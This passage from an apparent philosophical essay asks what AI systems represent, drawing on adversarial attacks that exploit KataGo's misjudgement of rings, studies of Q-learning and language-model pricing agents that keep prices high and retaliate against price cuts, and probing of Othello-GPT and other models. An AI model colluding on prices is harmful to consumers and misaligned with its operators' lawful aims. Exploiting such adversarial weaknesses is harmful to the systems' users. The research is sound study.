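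The adversary's first trick, which had little to do with living groups, was to leave some stones in an area that KataGo controlled. KataGo, playing without search, passed, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them, but under the Tromp–Taylor rules the stones stayed, and KataGo got no points for the area. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of these games. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

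Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the repaired KataGo and got a very different adversary, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games in which KataGo played without search. They measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human player, the adversary still won 95.7 per cent of its games. At ten million visits, it won 72 per cent of 50 games.

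This adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs easily beat the adversary. A high win rate against one opponent, even a superhuman one, can come from a single weakness in that opponent, so it is very weak evidence of how well the winner understands Go.

KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning are more informative than the game results. In a typical loss, the estimate stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and collapsed shortly before the capture, often only one move before. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, including one in which the bot had a nine-stone head start. A person can therefore learn to exploit the weakness, which doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves.

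### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after further training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested KataGo after it had trained on such positions for more than twice as long. A new adversary won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. Its ring was larger and longer than the original one.

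Tseng and colleagues also ran a nine-round arms race. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. KataGo learned to beat every adversary it had trained against, yet the last adversary in the series won 42 per cent of its games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 81 per cent of its games at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent when KataGo searched more deeply, at 4,096 visits.

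A third attempt changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information crosses the board in many short steps. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer, whose layers can compare distant points directly, and their program reached top human strength with enough search. At 65,536 visits, it lost 78 per cent of its games to an adversary trained against it. Combining the two designs may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network that does so judges ring positions better. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed KataGo's weakness to such attacks among the known flaws of superhuman programs.

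### Did KataGo have the concept of a living group?

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that the network had learned a local method of judging groups. Such a method could count liberties by keeping a running total from one stone to the next. This gives the right count for a row of stones, but in a ring the total can go round again and include the same liberties twice. A ring with eight liberties could then look as safe as a group with sixteen. Wu also found that in many positions the misjudgement disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the stones inside it remained surrounded. This kind of change helps distinguish a concept from a shortcut, because it matters to players whether stones are surrounded, while the closed loop in itself hardly matters.

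The transformer's losses count against the part of this explanation that blames convolution, but they do not rule out a shortcut. Large rings whose survival is in doubt are very rare in ordinary games, so a shortcut that fails only on rings would rarely hurt any type of network in self-play. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause.

The failed repairs also suggest that what KataGo learned was narrow. Tseng and colleagues note that the new attacks differ mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the stones inside it, and that people handle all of them easily. KataGo apparently needed a new lesson for each shape, unlike a novice who has learned to watch for rings. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these programs fail to represent cyclic shapes.

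KataGo's misjudgement of rings does not show that it lacks the concept of a living group. People who know what a prime number is often take 91 for one, and their mistake doesn't mean that they were thinking about some other property, "prime or 91". One reason to interpret them as mistaken is that they change their minds when someone points out that 91 is 7 × 13. Similarly, when KataGo's search reaches the capture, its estimated chance of winning collapses, and deeper search gives more accurate judgements of the decisive positions. The program as a whole can therefore revise its judgement that a ring is safe.

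That observation concerns the network and the search together. The network alone may use the narrower method, with the search sometimes making up for it. So "KataGo thought its group was alive" could fairly describe the program even if its network contained no state that meant *alive*.

Training provides a standard of error for some of the outputs. The developers trained one output to predict the winner and another to predict who will own each point. On a theory that ties content to the function a state acquired in training, an estimate of 99 per cent in a lost game is wrong. The states between the board and these outputs had no such explicit target. One of them might mean *alive* and be wrong about rings, or it might mean *has many liberties by local count* and be right about them. This is the same problem as with the duck detector, except that experimenters can produce as many rings as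 they like, and they know from the failed repairs how the network's responses change when rings lead to losses in training. Training on rings corrected the network's judgement of some shapes but not others, which fits a collection of local methods better than a single concept that had received too little training.

### Price wars between lookup tables

Go programs play to win, so the purpose of a capture is clear. Economists have made a more complicated claim about pricing programs, that they punish rivals for cheating. Punishing someone means responding to what they did as an offence, so the claim is partly about the content of the response.

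The best-known experiment is by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020). Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated it on a large scale and describe its design in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). Two simulated firms sell similar products and choose among 15 prices in every period. Each sees only the two prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. If both firms cared only about the current period, they would settle at about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.93.

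Each firm uses Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for every price in every situation. After charging price a in situation s, earning profit π and arriving in situation s′, it updates the entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ × the highest Q in s′].

The learning rate α is 0.15, and δ, the weight on the future, is 0.95. During training, the program usually charges the price with the highest value but sometimes tries another at random, and it does this less often as training goes on. After training, it always charges the best price in the table for each situation. The program is a small version of Block's machine, except that a learning procedure filled in the replies instead of a programmer.

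The programs end up charging well above the competitive price. To find out why, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program lowered its price in response, and then both prices climbed back to where they had been. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a scheme of reward and punishment like that of a cartel, whose members keep prices high because anyone who cheats will suffer for it. The interpretation has been influential, and *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) still uses a pattern of punishing and then forgiving as one of its three signs of tacit collusion.

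Other economists soon found ways to get the same results without punishment. Abada and Lambin traced high prices to poor exploration, in which the programs stop trying alternatives before they discover that undercutting is profitable. Epivent and Lambin forced a program to raise its price instead of cutting it and saw the same price war, even though a firm benefits when a rival raises its price and so has little reason to punish the increase. Den Boer and colleagues constructed pairs of strategies that produce the price cut and recovery but are neither in equilibrium nor punishment schemes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) described how two programs' learning processes can become linked so that both keep cooperating. Banchio and Mantegazza still call this collusion because its results are indistinguishable from those of a market in which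 firms punish each other.

### Testing the punishment hypothesis

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs, froze their tables and applied several of these tests to every pair. The original pattern appeared again, with the rival's price falling after a forced undercut in 1,013 pairs and both prices returning to their earlier level or cycle in 1,006. But in 960 pairs, the rival's price also fell after a forced increase.

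The return to high prices needs little explanation. Two frozen tables determine which of the 225 situations follows each situation, so any sequence must eventually repeat itself. In each of 914 pairs, every possible starting point led to the same final price or cycle. Prices in these pairs would return after any disturbance, so their return is not evidence of a response to cheating. Pairs of random, untrained tables also went back to their earlier prices in 70.4 per cent of trials, though more slowly than the trained pairs, which did so in 99.2 per cent.

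Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested the programs against new opponents. One opponent charged a high price until the program undercut it, then charged the competitive price from then on. Of 2,048 programs, 1,577 undercut it within four periods, which ended the high prices permanently. The researchers also paired programs from separate training runs. On a scale from 0 for the competitive price to 1 for the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134, so whatever kept prices high between the original partners did not carry over to new ones.

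Tables of this size could have contained a real punishment rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote such a rule by hand, which charges the competitive price for as long as the rival undercuts and then forgives the rival. So the fact that the programs are lookup tables does not explain why they lack one. Even among tables, then, one can distinguish a pattern of replies that amounts to punishment from one that does not, which matters for Block's argument.

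Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, nevertheless classify the same kind of Q-learning programs as punishers. In their experiment, the rival answered a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the firm that had cheated lost money. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also found that a one-period undercut loses money in 92 per cent of their pairs, but the best possible plan they calculated against each frozen partner raised profits by an average of 17.5 per cent. Tran and Yu count a response as enforcing high prices, whatever rule produces it, if it is stronger than current profit alone would justify and makes the cheating unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso require a rule that would make even the best plan for cheating unprofitable.

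The disagreement is therefore mostly about what counts as punishment, and more price data would not settle it. The stricter standard seems better for attributing content. If a program responds to a generous price increase in the same way as to an undercut, its response is not evidence of the content *the rival cheated*, even if it makes some cheating less profitable. The content "the rival's price is no longer the usual one" would fit both cases. Both responses could also come from a table that has no other response available.

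### Language models that set prices

Language models provide evidence that tables cannot, because they write about what they are doing. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in a market like Calvano's for 300 periods. They instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. In every period, each copy received up to 100 periods of prices and its own results, wrote plans and insights for its next turn, and chose a price. Prices rose above the competitive level under two sets of instructions, and rose further under the set that did not mention that a lower price usually sells more.

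The plans contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war, mostly as something to avoid. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of the finished runs, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Over 3,024 trials, the new prices were higher by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's mark-up over cost. They had also deleted the model's insights each time, which might have changed the prices by itself. But when they deleted the insights and inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by about the same amount. So the model used the sentences in a way that fits their English meaning.

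This is better evidence than the sentences alone, but it concerns what the model does once it has a plan. It does not show that the model would retaliate against a rival. As evidence of retaliation, Fish and colleagues relied on a statistical pattern in which a model's price tended to rise and fall with its competitor's previous price. Tran and Yu object that prices move together even when no firm is punishing another. In this market, a firm that maximizes only its current-period profit will respond to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price by 0.29 to 0.44 times as much.

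Tran and Yu copy a running market, force one firm in the copy to cut its price, and compare how the rival behaves in the two versions. Both versions use the same random numbers, so any difference comes from the cut, apart from some noise in running the models. Of nine language models that set prices without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut. It matched the cut almost exactly, although only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like results. Most of the models that wrote about price wars never started one.

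They also trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by rewarding it for profit against different rivals: a copy of itself, a rival that always repeated the model's last price (tit-for-tat), and a rival that cheated by undercutting. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table shows the results of one training run for each rival, with profit on a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (a cartel).

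| Rival in training | Profit with own copy | Response to a 10% cut, per unit of cut | Does cutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 0.10 | 0.00 | No clear gain or loss |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Cheater | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |

The models trained against tit-for-tat and against the cheater earned the same profits, and their ordinary play gives no reason to describe them differently. After a forced price cut, however, the model trained against tit-for-tat ignores the cut, while the one trained against the cheater matches it. The second result was less reliable than the table suggests, since only four of nine training runs against the cheater produced a model that punished.

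A change of currency exposed another habit. Multiplying every cost and price by ten changes nothing of economic importance, just as turning a Go board changes nothing of importance to the players. The model trained against its own copy had learned to add about half a unit to its cost. With a cost of 1 it charged 1.5, very close to the competitive price of 1.47. With a cost of 10 it charged 10.5, although the competitive price was now 14.7 and the monopoly price 19.3. On the scale from competition to monopoly its position fell from

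(1.5 − 1.47) / (1.93 − 1.47) ≈ 0.06 to (10.5 − 14.7) / (19.3 − 14.7) ≈ −0.9.

The system's price in the original market was therefore competitive only by coincidence, because of the units used there. It would have been wrong to interpret its output as meaning *the price at which neither firm gains by changing*, and ordinary play in that market would never have revealed the mistake.

Results with language models also depend on the model's setup and its rival. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that models which saw the full record of both firms' prices and named one price per period could keep prices high when they played each other. Models that received summaries and gave a probability for each possible price, to be used over many periods, moved towards competition. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because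 of its legal meaning. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that prices were 22 per cent above the competitive level when the models were alike, but only 10 per cent above when one was more patient than the other, and 7 per cent when one had more data. An attribution such as "the model is keeping to a cartel" may therefore be true of a model only when it has a particular memory, output format and rival.

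### The AI Economist

The real system most similar to the Economic AI is probably the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues presented in 2022. Simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. A planner sets income tax rates and shares out the revenue. The workers learn to earn more while avoiding effort, and the planner learns to set taxes that balance equality and productivity well. Some workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes, which reduced their tax.

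Like the Economic AI, the planner guides an economy, and its success depends on how other players respond to its outputs. Engineers have already given its tax schedules a plain interpretation, in which each number is the rate for a certain range of income. Each schedule could also be linked to a probability distribution over the strategies that workers adopt under it, but nothing in the planner's behaviour gives us reason to treat that distribution as a second content. The economy is also a simulation with no stock indices, and the workers learn alongside the planner, as the pricing programs learned alongside their partners.

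To apply the stranger test here, experimenters could give the planner workers from a different training run, some of whom shift their income between years and some of whom do not. If the planner changed its taxes to suit the workers' strategies before the effects of those strategies on revenue appeared, this would be some evidence that its outputs depend on information about strategies. If it kept the same tax schedule, the distribution would be only an effect of the taxes.

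### What outward play leaves open

Experimenters can examine every reply in a pricing table with 225 situations, which nobody can do for Go. Examining them all would still not answer Block's objection. Suppose one program stores a price for each situation, and another predicts the rival's next price, calculates the profit from each possible reply and picks the most profitable one. If they choose the same price in all 225 situations, no test within this market can tell them apart.

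Whether the difference matters depends on the theory of content. An interpretationist who looks only at behaviour would attribute the same states to both programs. A functional-role theorist would not, because only the second program, like the toy system that estimated demand, has an intermediate step whose role can be assessed. Adding a sixteenth price to the market might distinguish the programs, since the table has no entry for it. But the designer could have stored the extra entries, and for any finite set of tests there is a table that passes.

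Lyre concludes that behaving like an intelligent system is necessary for being one but not sufficient, and that one must also understand something of the system's internal structure. A network the size of KataGo's cannot store a reply to every position, so the remaining possibilities are different kinds of calculation. A move that prepares a capture ten moves later could come from working through those ten moves or from recognising a pattern that has often led to captures. Researchers looking for planning inside networks try to distinguish these two processes by finding a state that corresponds to a future move and changing it.

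## Evidence from reading and altering internal states

If a pricing program works by predicting its rival's next price, changing the internal state that holds the prediction should change the price the program charges. A neural network's internal states are not labeled, so researchers train a probe to find the relevant one, compare the probe with controls, and then alter the activations that the probe reads.

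### From activations to a claim about content

A researcher starts by choosing a property, such as whether a square on a game board is empty, black or white. She runs the network on thousands of inputs for which she knows the answer, records the activations in one layer each time, and trains a probe to predict the answer from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

p(x) = softmax(Wx + b),

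where x is the list of activations, W contains a weight for each activation and each possible answer, and b adds a constant for each answer. Every answer gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67, 24 and 9 per cent. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer:

p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The extra layer lets the probe respond to combinations of activations that a weighted sum would miss.

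The researcher then tests the probe on new inputs. A high score rules out mere memorisation of the examples, but the probe may still have computed the property itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training can learn any task from them.

Hewitt and Liang therefore trained probes on random labels as well. In the real task, probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had the same randomly assigned tag in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the tags. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A nonlinear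 probe scored 97.3 on the real task and 92.8 on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to show that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This is too strong, because the control score depends on more than the probe's ability to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that the control score dropped substantially when the probes read an untrained network instead. Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), object that the random control task is also unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag.

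A more informative control tests for the specific shortcut that a researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that separate a language model's successful states from its failed ones. Some positions in the sequence had higher success rates than others, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls.

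Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asks how well one could predict the property without the network at all. A simple description of the input sets a floor, the best possible prediction sets a ceiling, and the probe gets credit only for its share of the gap:

share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Earlier researchers had trained probes that read users' age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. Garg found that a classifier that only counted short runs of words and letters in the conversation reached 92 to 98 per cent, so those probes provide hardly any evidence about the chatbot. Probes for whether a statement is true had a much larger advantage over a classifier that used only the wording. After training on comparisons of numbers, they judged statements about Spanish translations with 97 per cent accuracy, while the wording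 classifier scored 49 per cent, which is about chance. The probes therefore closed 94 per cent of the gap between the wording classifier and perfect accuracy ((0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94).

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the activations contain the information. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations, for instance by adding a multiple of the probe's weights for one answer, and check whether the output changes as it should if the activations have the proposed content. They should also push the activations equally far in random directions, since any large disturbance might change the output.

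An intervention is also better evidence of content when the proposed content predicts a different and detailed result for each change. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a pattern in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. A pattern for bridges or famous landmarks would also respond, so researchers checked that only this bridge produced the strongest activation. When they amplified the pattern, the model brought every conversation round to the bridge and even named it as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. This shows that the pattern affects the output and has something to do with the bridge. It does not show whether the pattern is an instruction to mention the bridge or a report that the bridge has come up, because an instruction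 and a false report would have had the same effect.

### Harding's three conditions

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a property for a system that performs some task. The first two are that the pattern bears information about the property and that the system uses that information to perform the task (*Representation in large language models*, 2025). The third, as Herrmann and Levinstein summarise it in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), is that the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

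Probes provide evidence for the first condition. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), connect them with the informational theories of content, using mutual information, a looser notion than Dretske's that allows for error. It measures how much one's uncertainty about the property falls when one learns the activations. If a disc is equally likely to be black or white, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If a probe is right 90 per cent of the time for either colour, the uncertainty that remains is

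−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about the colour.

This condition is easy to meet. As Pimentel and colleagues note, activations can never carry more information about a property than the input does. A complete list of the moves in a game determines the whole board, so it carries all the information about the board before any network has processed it. A network can put that information into a form that a simple procedure can extract, so the limits on the probe's power matter.

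Interventions provide evidence for the second condition, but it is less clear what would be evidence for the third, misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* leaves it out of its criteria. Harding includes it because misrepresentation is supposed to explain failure in the same way that representation explains success. The objection to this reasoning is that neither explains anything alone. Herrmann and Levinstein regard the condition as redundant for their purposes because they require beliefs to be accurate, and a standard of accuracy already assumes that a state can be inaccurate.

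The condition is worth keeping for attributions of content, but no experiment can test it without also choosing which content to attribute. If changing the duck detector's internal response to a decoy changes its output, the experiment shows that the response affects the output in an unusual case, but deciding whether that case is an error still requires a theory of content.

### Othello-GPT

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight grid. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change to the player's colour. The game starts with four discs in the centre, which leaves 60 squares to play on.

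Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as A4 or H6, and the model learned only to predict the next move. It never received a board, the rules or the colour of a disc. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Li and colleagues then trained another copy without the games that open on C5, a quarter of the possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, which memorised games could not explain.

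To test whether the network tracked the board, researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal states. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4 per cent of squares, not much better than the 26.7 per cent for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7 per cent at the seventh layer, but at least 25 per cent on the untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a nonlinear probe may compute the board itself rather than read it from the network. The probes' failure on the untrained network is some evidence against this, but training might only have preserved the moves in a form that made the board easier for the probe to compute.

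Li and colleagues therefore altered the board that the probe read. They chose a disc, say a white one on E6, and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe read it as black:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the target board and α sets the size of each step. They repeated this over five layers, because later layers otherwise partly restored the original colour. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper on which several layers write and from which several layers read.

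Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. For an altered board with N legal moves, Li and colleagues took the N moves that the network rated highest and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors when they edited its activations and 2.68 when they did not. On 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The second result is more impressive because the network cannot have learned the right moves for those boards from any game in its training.

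Attributing the proposed content lets us predict a particular set of moves for each altered board, so this is much better evidence than the amplified bridge. The altered states also bear on Harding's third condition, because the network's moves now fit a board that differs from the one its input describes. But the researchers caused that mismatch. One could look for natural cases among the network's rare illegal predictions. For each one, researchers could check whether the probe reads a disc wrongly, whether the illegal move would be legal on the misread board, and whether correcting that disc in the network's internal state removes the mistake.

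### Black and white, mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of the choice of property. When they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), a linear probe on the same network reached 99.6 per cent accuracy.

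The labels matter because a linear probe gives an activation the same weight on every turn. Suppose an activation is positive when a disc belongs to the player about to move and negative when it belongs to the opponent. A positive value then means a black disc when Black is about to move and a white disc when White is. A linear probe for "black" will therefore be wrong on half the turns, but a nonlinear probe can take account of whose turn it is. The words "mine" and "yours" are the researchers' own, since Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves and has no side.

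Garg later compared these probes with a simple record of which player had placed each disc, ignoring every change of colour after that. A classifier with this record was right about 80 per cent of squares. The linear probe for black and white scored 74 per cent in this test, which gives it a negative share of the gap:

(0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30.

The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99 per cent, which is 92 per cent of the way from its baseline to a perfect score. The activations must therefore reflect the changes of colour.

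The linear result also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations in each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way led to an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Erasing a disc led to an average of 0.02, compared with 2.73.

Later researchers got similar results with other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models and found that all of them learned the board layout, with up to 99 per cent accuracy. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports on networks trained on games with different sets of rules. Linear probes could read the board for every set, though less accurately than in networks trained on only one.

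### A board or a set of local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual account, in which the network first updates a model of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues had already found evidence that does not fit this account. From about the middle of a game, the right moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete, correct board. They suggest that the network has a simpler method for late positions, where few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But altering the network's model of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, with an average of only 0.11 errors. The network therefore seems to have more than one way of predicting moves, and its model of the board affects at least one of them.

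*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) tests whether a network's predictions are consistent with a single model of the game, using two facts about Othello. First, different lists of moves can lead to the same board with the same player to move, and the same continuations are then legal. A network fails the first test if it accepts a continuation after one list but rejects it after another that leads to the same position. Second, different boards usually allow different continuations, and a network fails the second test if it does not distinguish such boards. A network can predict the next move almost perfectly and still fail the second test, because boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later.

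In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues gave trained networks a small amount of information about a new task and examined how the networks extrapolated from it. A network that relies on the board should treat two positions alike when their discs are alike. The Othello networks relied more on the set of legal next moves, so they tended to treat positions with the same legal moves alike even when the discs were different.

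These results are compatible with those of the interventions, since Othello-GPT's states can carry information about the board and affect its moves even if further training draws more on a summary of which moves are legal. The original training rewarded that summary, because two boards with the same legal moves call for the same prediction. On a theory that ties content to training, this is some reason to describe the content of at least the later states as *legal here* rather than as anything about discs.

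A network can use local rules and also represent the board, since a rule about three neighbouring squares needs some record of what is on them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes neurons with decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, and checks the trees against probes for the board, for discs that have just changed colour and for the square just played. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, suggests that such a mixture is typical and that competence is often spread over fragments, each reliable in a limited area. Othello-GPT's representations of the 64 squares may have clear contents even if nothing in the network corresponds to the general rule for a legal move.

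### Readable information that does not affect the output

Othello is an unusually favourable case, because a network needs the state of the board for nearly every prediction. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) examined six sizes of the language model Pythia, each at eight points in training. Probes predicted the right answers to simple tasks from the models' activations. Given a randomly chosen positive example and a randomly chosen negative one, the probes ranked them correctly at least 99 per cent of the time in every model, from the first point tested, 1,000 steps into training.

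Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured the average effect e on the model's preference for the right answer. To allow for disturbance in general, the study compared e with the effects of random directions of the same size:

z = (e − average random effect) / (standard deviation of random effects).

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training point, z was between −2 and 2, so the probe's direction did about as well as a random one. In four others it made the answers worse, all within the first 2,000 steps. It improved them only in the largest model after 8,000 steps, and that effect was gone by step 16,000. About two of 48 tests would be expected to fall outside this range by chance, so the single improvement means little.

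Xun concludes that information becomes readable before it becomes causal, and warns that a good probe does not imply that one can steer the model. The warning is justified, but the conclusion about timing is less secure. The study did not test the untrained models, so it cannot show when the property became readable or whether training caused this. The intervention was also deliberately weak. It was a single push in one layer, and in Othello-GPT later layers partly undid changes of that kind. In the two largest models, random pushes typically shifted the answer scores by about 0.03, while the largest effect of the probe's direction anywhere in the study was 0.016. The method could easily have missed a small real effect.

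Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, compared two sets of components in Gemma-2-2B. The first contributed to a probe's score for toxic language, and the second to the model's prediction of the next word or part of a word. Removing components found only in the first set cut the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the model's top prediction. Removing those found only in the second changed the prediction every time and lowered the score by 0.7. The separation was less complete for truthfulness, where removing the first set changed the prediction in a quarter of cases.

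Harding's second condition concerns use in a particular task, so a failed intervention counts against the model's use of its toxicity state only in the task that the experimenters tested, and only if their method was sensitive enough to detect that use. The model may still use the state in other tasks or later in the text. For example, if a report quotes an insult and then says that a website took the post down, the next word may be "removed" regardless of the toxicity state, but the state might affect the model's predictions several sentences later.

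### The map user and the mapmaker

Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, argues that even if a state meets all of Harding's conditions, this does not show that the system could acquire another such state. For example, two systems have the same correct map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes on it, including routes nobody has asked about. Both then receive reports about a new environment with the same six places but possibly different passages between them. The reports specify whether a passage connects each of the 15 pairs of places. One system draws a new map from the reports, while the other keeps using the old one. Before the reports arrived, both would have given the same answer to every question about the first map, so no test of how they use it could have revealed this difference.

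The way in which a system learns matters too. In Wu's second example, a system sorts devices by a rule about four features. It can adopt a new rule from a full description and apply it correctly to every device, but it cannot work out the same rule from labelled examples, even when the examples leave only one possibility. Wu generalises from such cases:

| What the evidence establishes | What one may then attribute | What needs more evidence |
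|---|---|---|
| A state follows something through different presentations and affects the output | Recognition across those presentations | Learning to make new distinctions |
| A working procedure applies a rule or a map | Correct use in its domain, including untested cases | Discovering the rule or making the map |
| The system repeatedly learns from full descriptions | Learning when given the rule | Learning from examples |
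| The system repeatedly learns from sufficient examples | Learning from examples of that kind | Choosing which examples to gather |
| The system keeps what it learned through certain interruptions | Retention in those conditions | Longer or wider retention |

Wu puts Othello-GPT in the second row. The computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the network as evidence that language models build models of the world, and Wu accepts this as a claim that the network has a representation of the board that plays a role in prediction. Training produced that representation from examples, but training included a procedure for changing the weights, which the finished network lacks. Whether the finished network could learn the rules of another game is a separate question.

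As Wu acknowledges, the argument shows only that a system can use one map without being able to learn another. Someone who knows how a system learned its map may still have good reason to think that it could learn another. Wu also leaves open whether some theories of content require more of a system than using a map. Still, even if one of the Economic AI's states represented how banks choose between lending and holding, and changing that state changed its advice in the right way, this would not show that the AI could work out the strategies of a new kind of lender. The tests in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* address that question more directly, because they examine what a network does with new information.

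### Belief and behaviour

Some researchers want to attribute beliefs to language models based on their internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for this. The states should be accurate, be coherent with one another, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model does. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that states could largely meet these standards without being beliefs.

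Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. A builder who believes that a job will cost £9,000 may plan as if it will cost £12,000, because running out of money would be much worse than having some left over. She accepts the higher figure without believing it, but her acceptance guides what she does and fits with her other plans, as a belief would. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief should respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are far too coarse to detect this difference, and that researchers should start from behaviour in a wide range of contexts.

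One can test the argument by designing the experiment it seems to require. An experimenter would give a language model the same claim about a cost in several situations, changing only the evidence for the claim in some and only the stakes in others, and record the supposed belief state each time. A state that follows the evidence and ignores the stakes resembles belief, while one that shifts with the stakes resembles acceptance. This experiment uses an ordinary probe. The coarseness that Friedman and Duede criticize comes mostly from the data, which usually consist of isolated statements labelled true or false, and they mention that designing a suitable dataset would be a research task.

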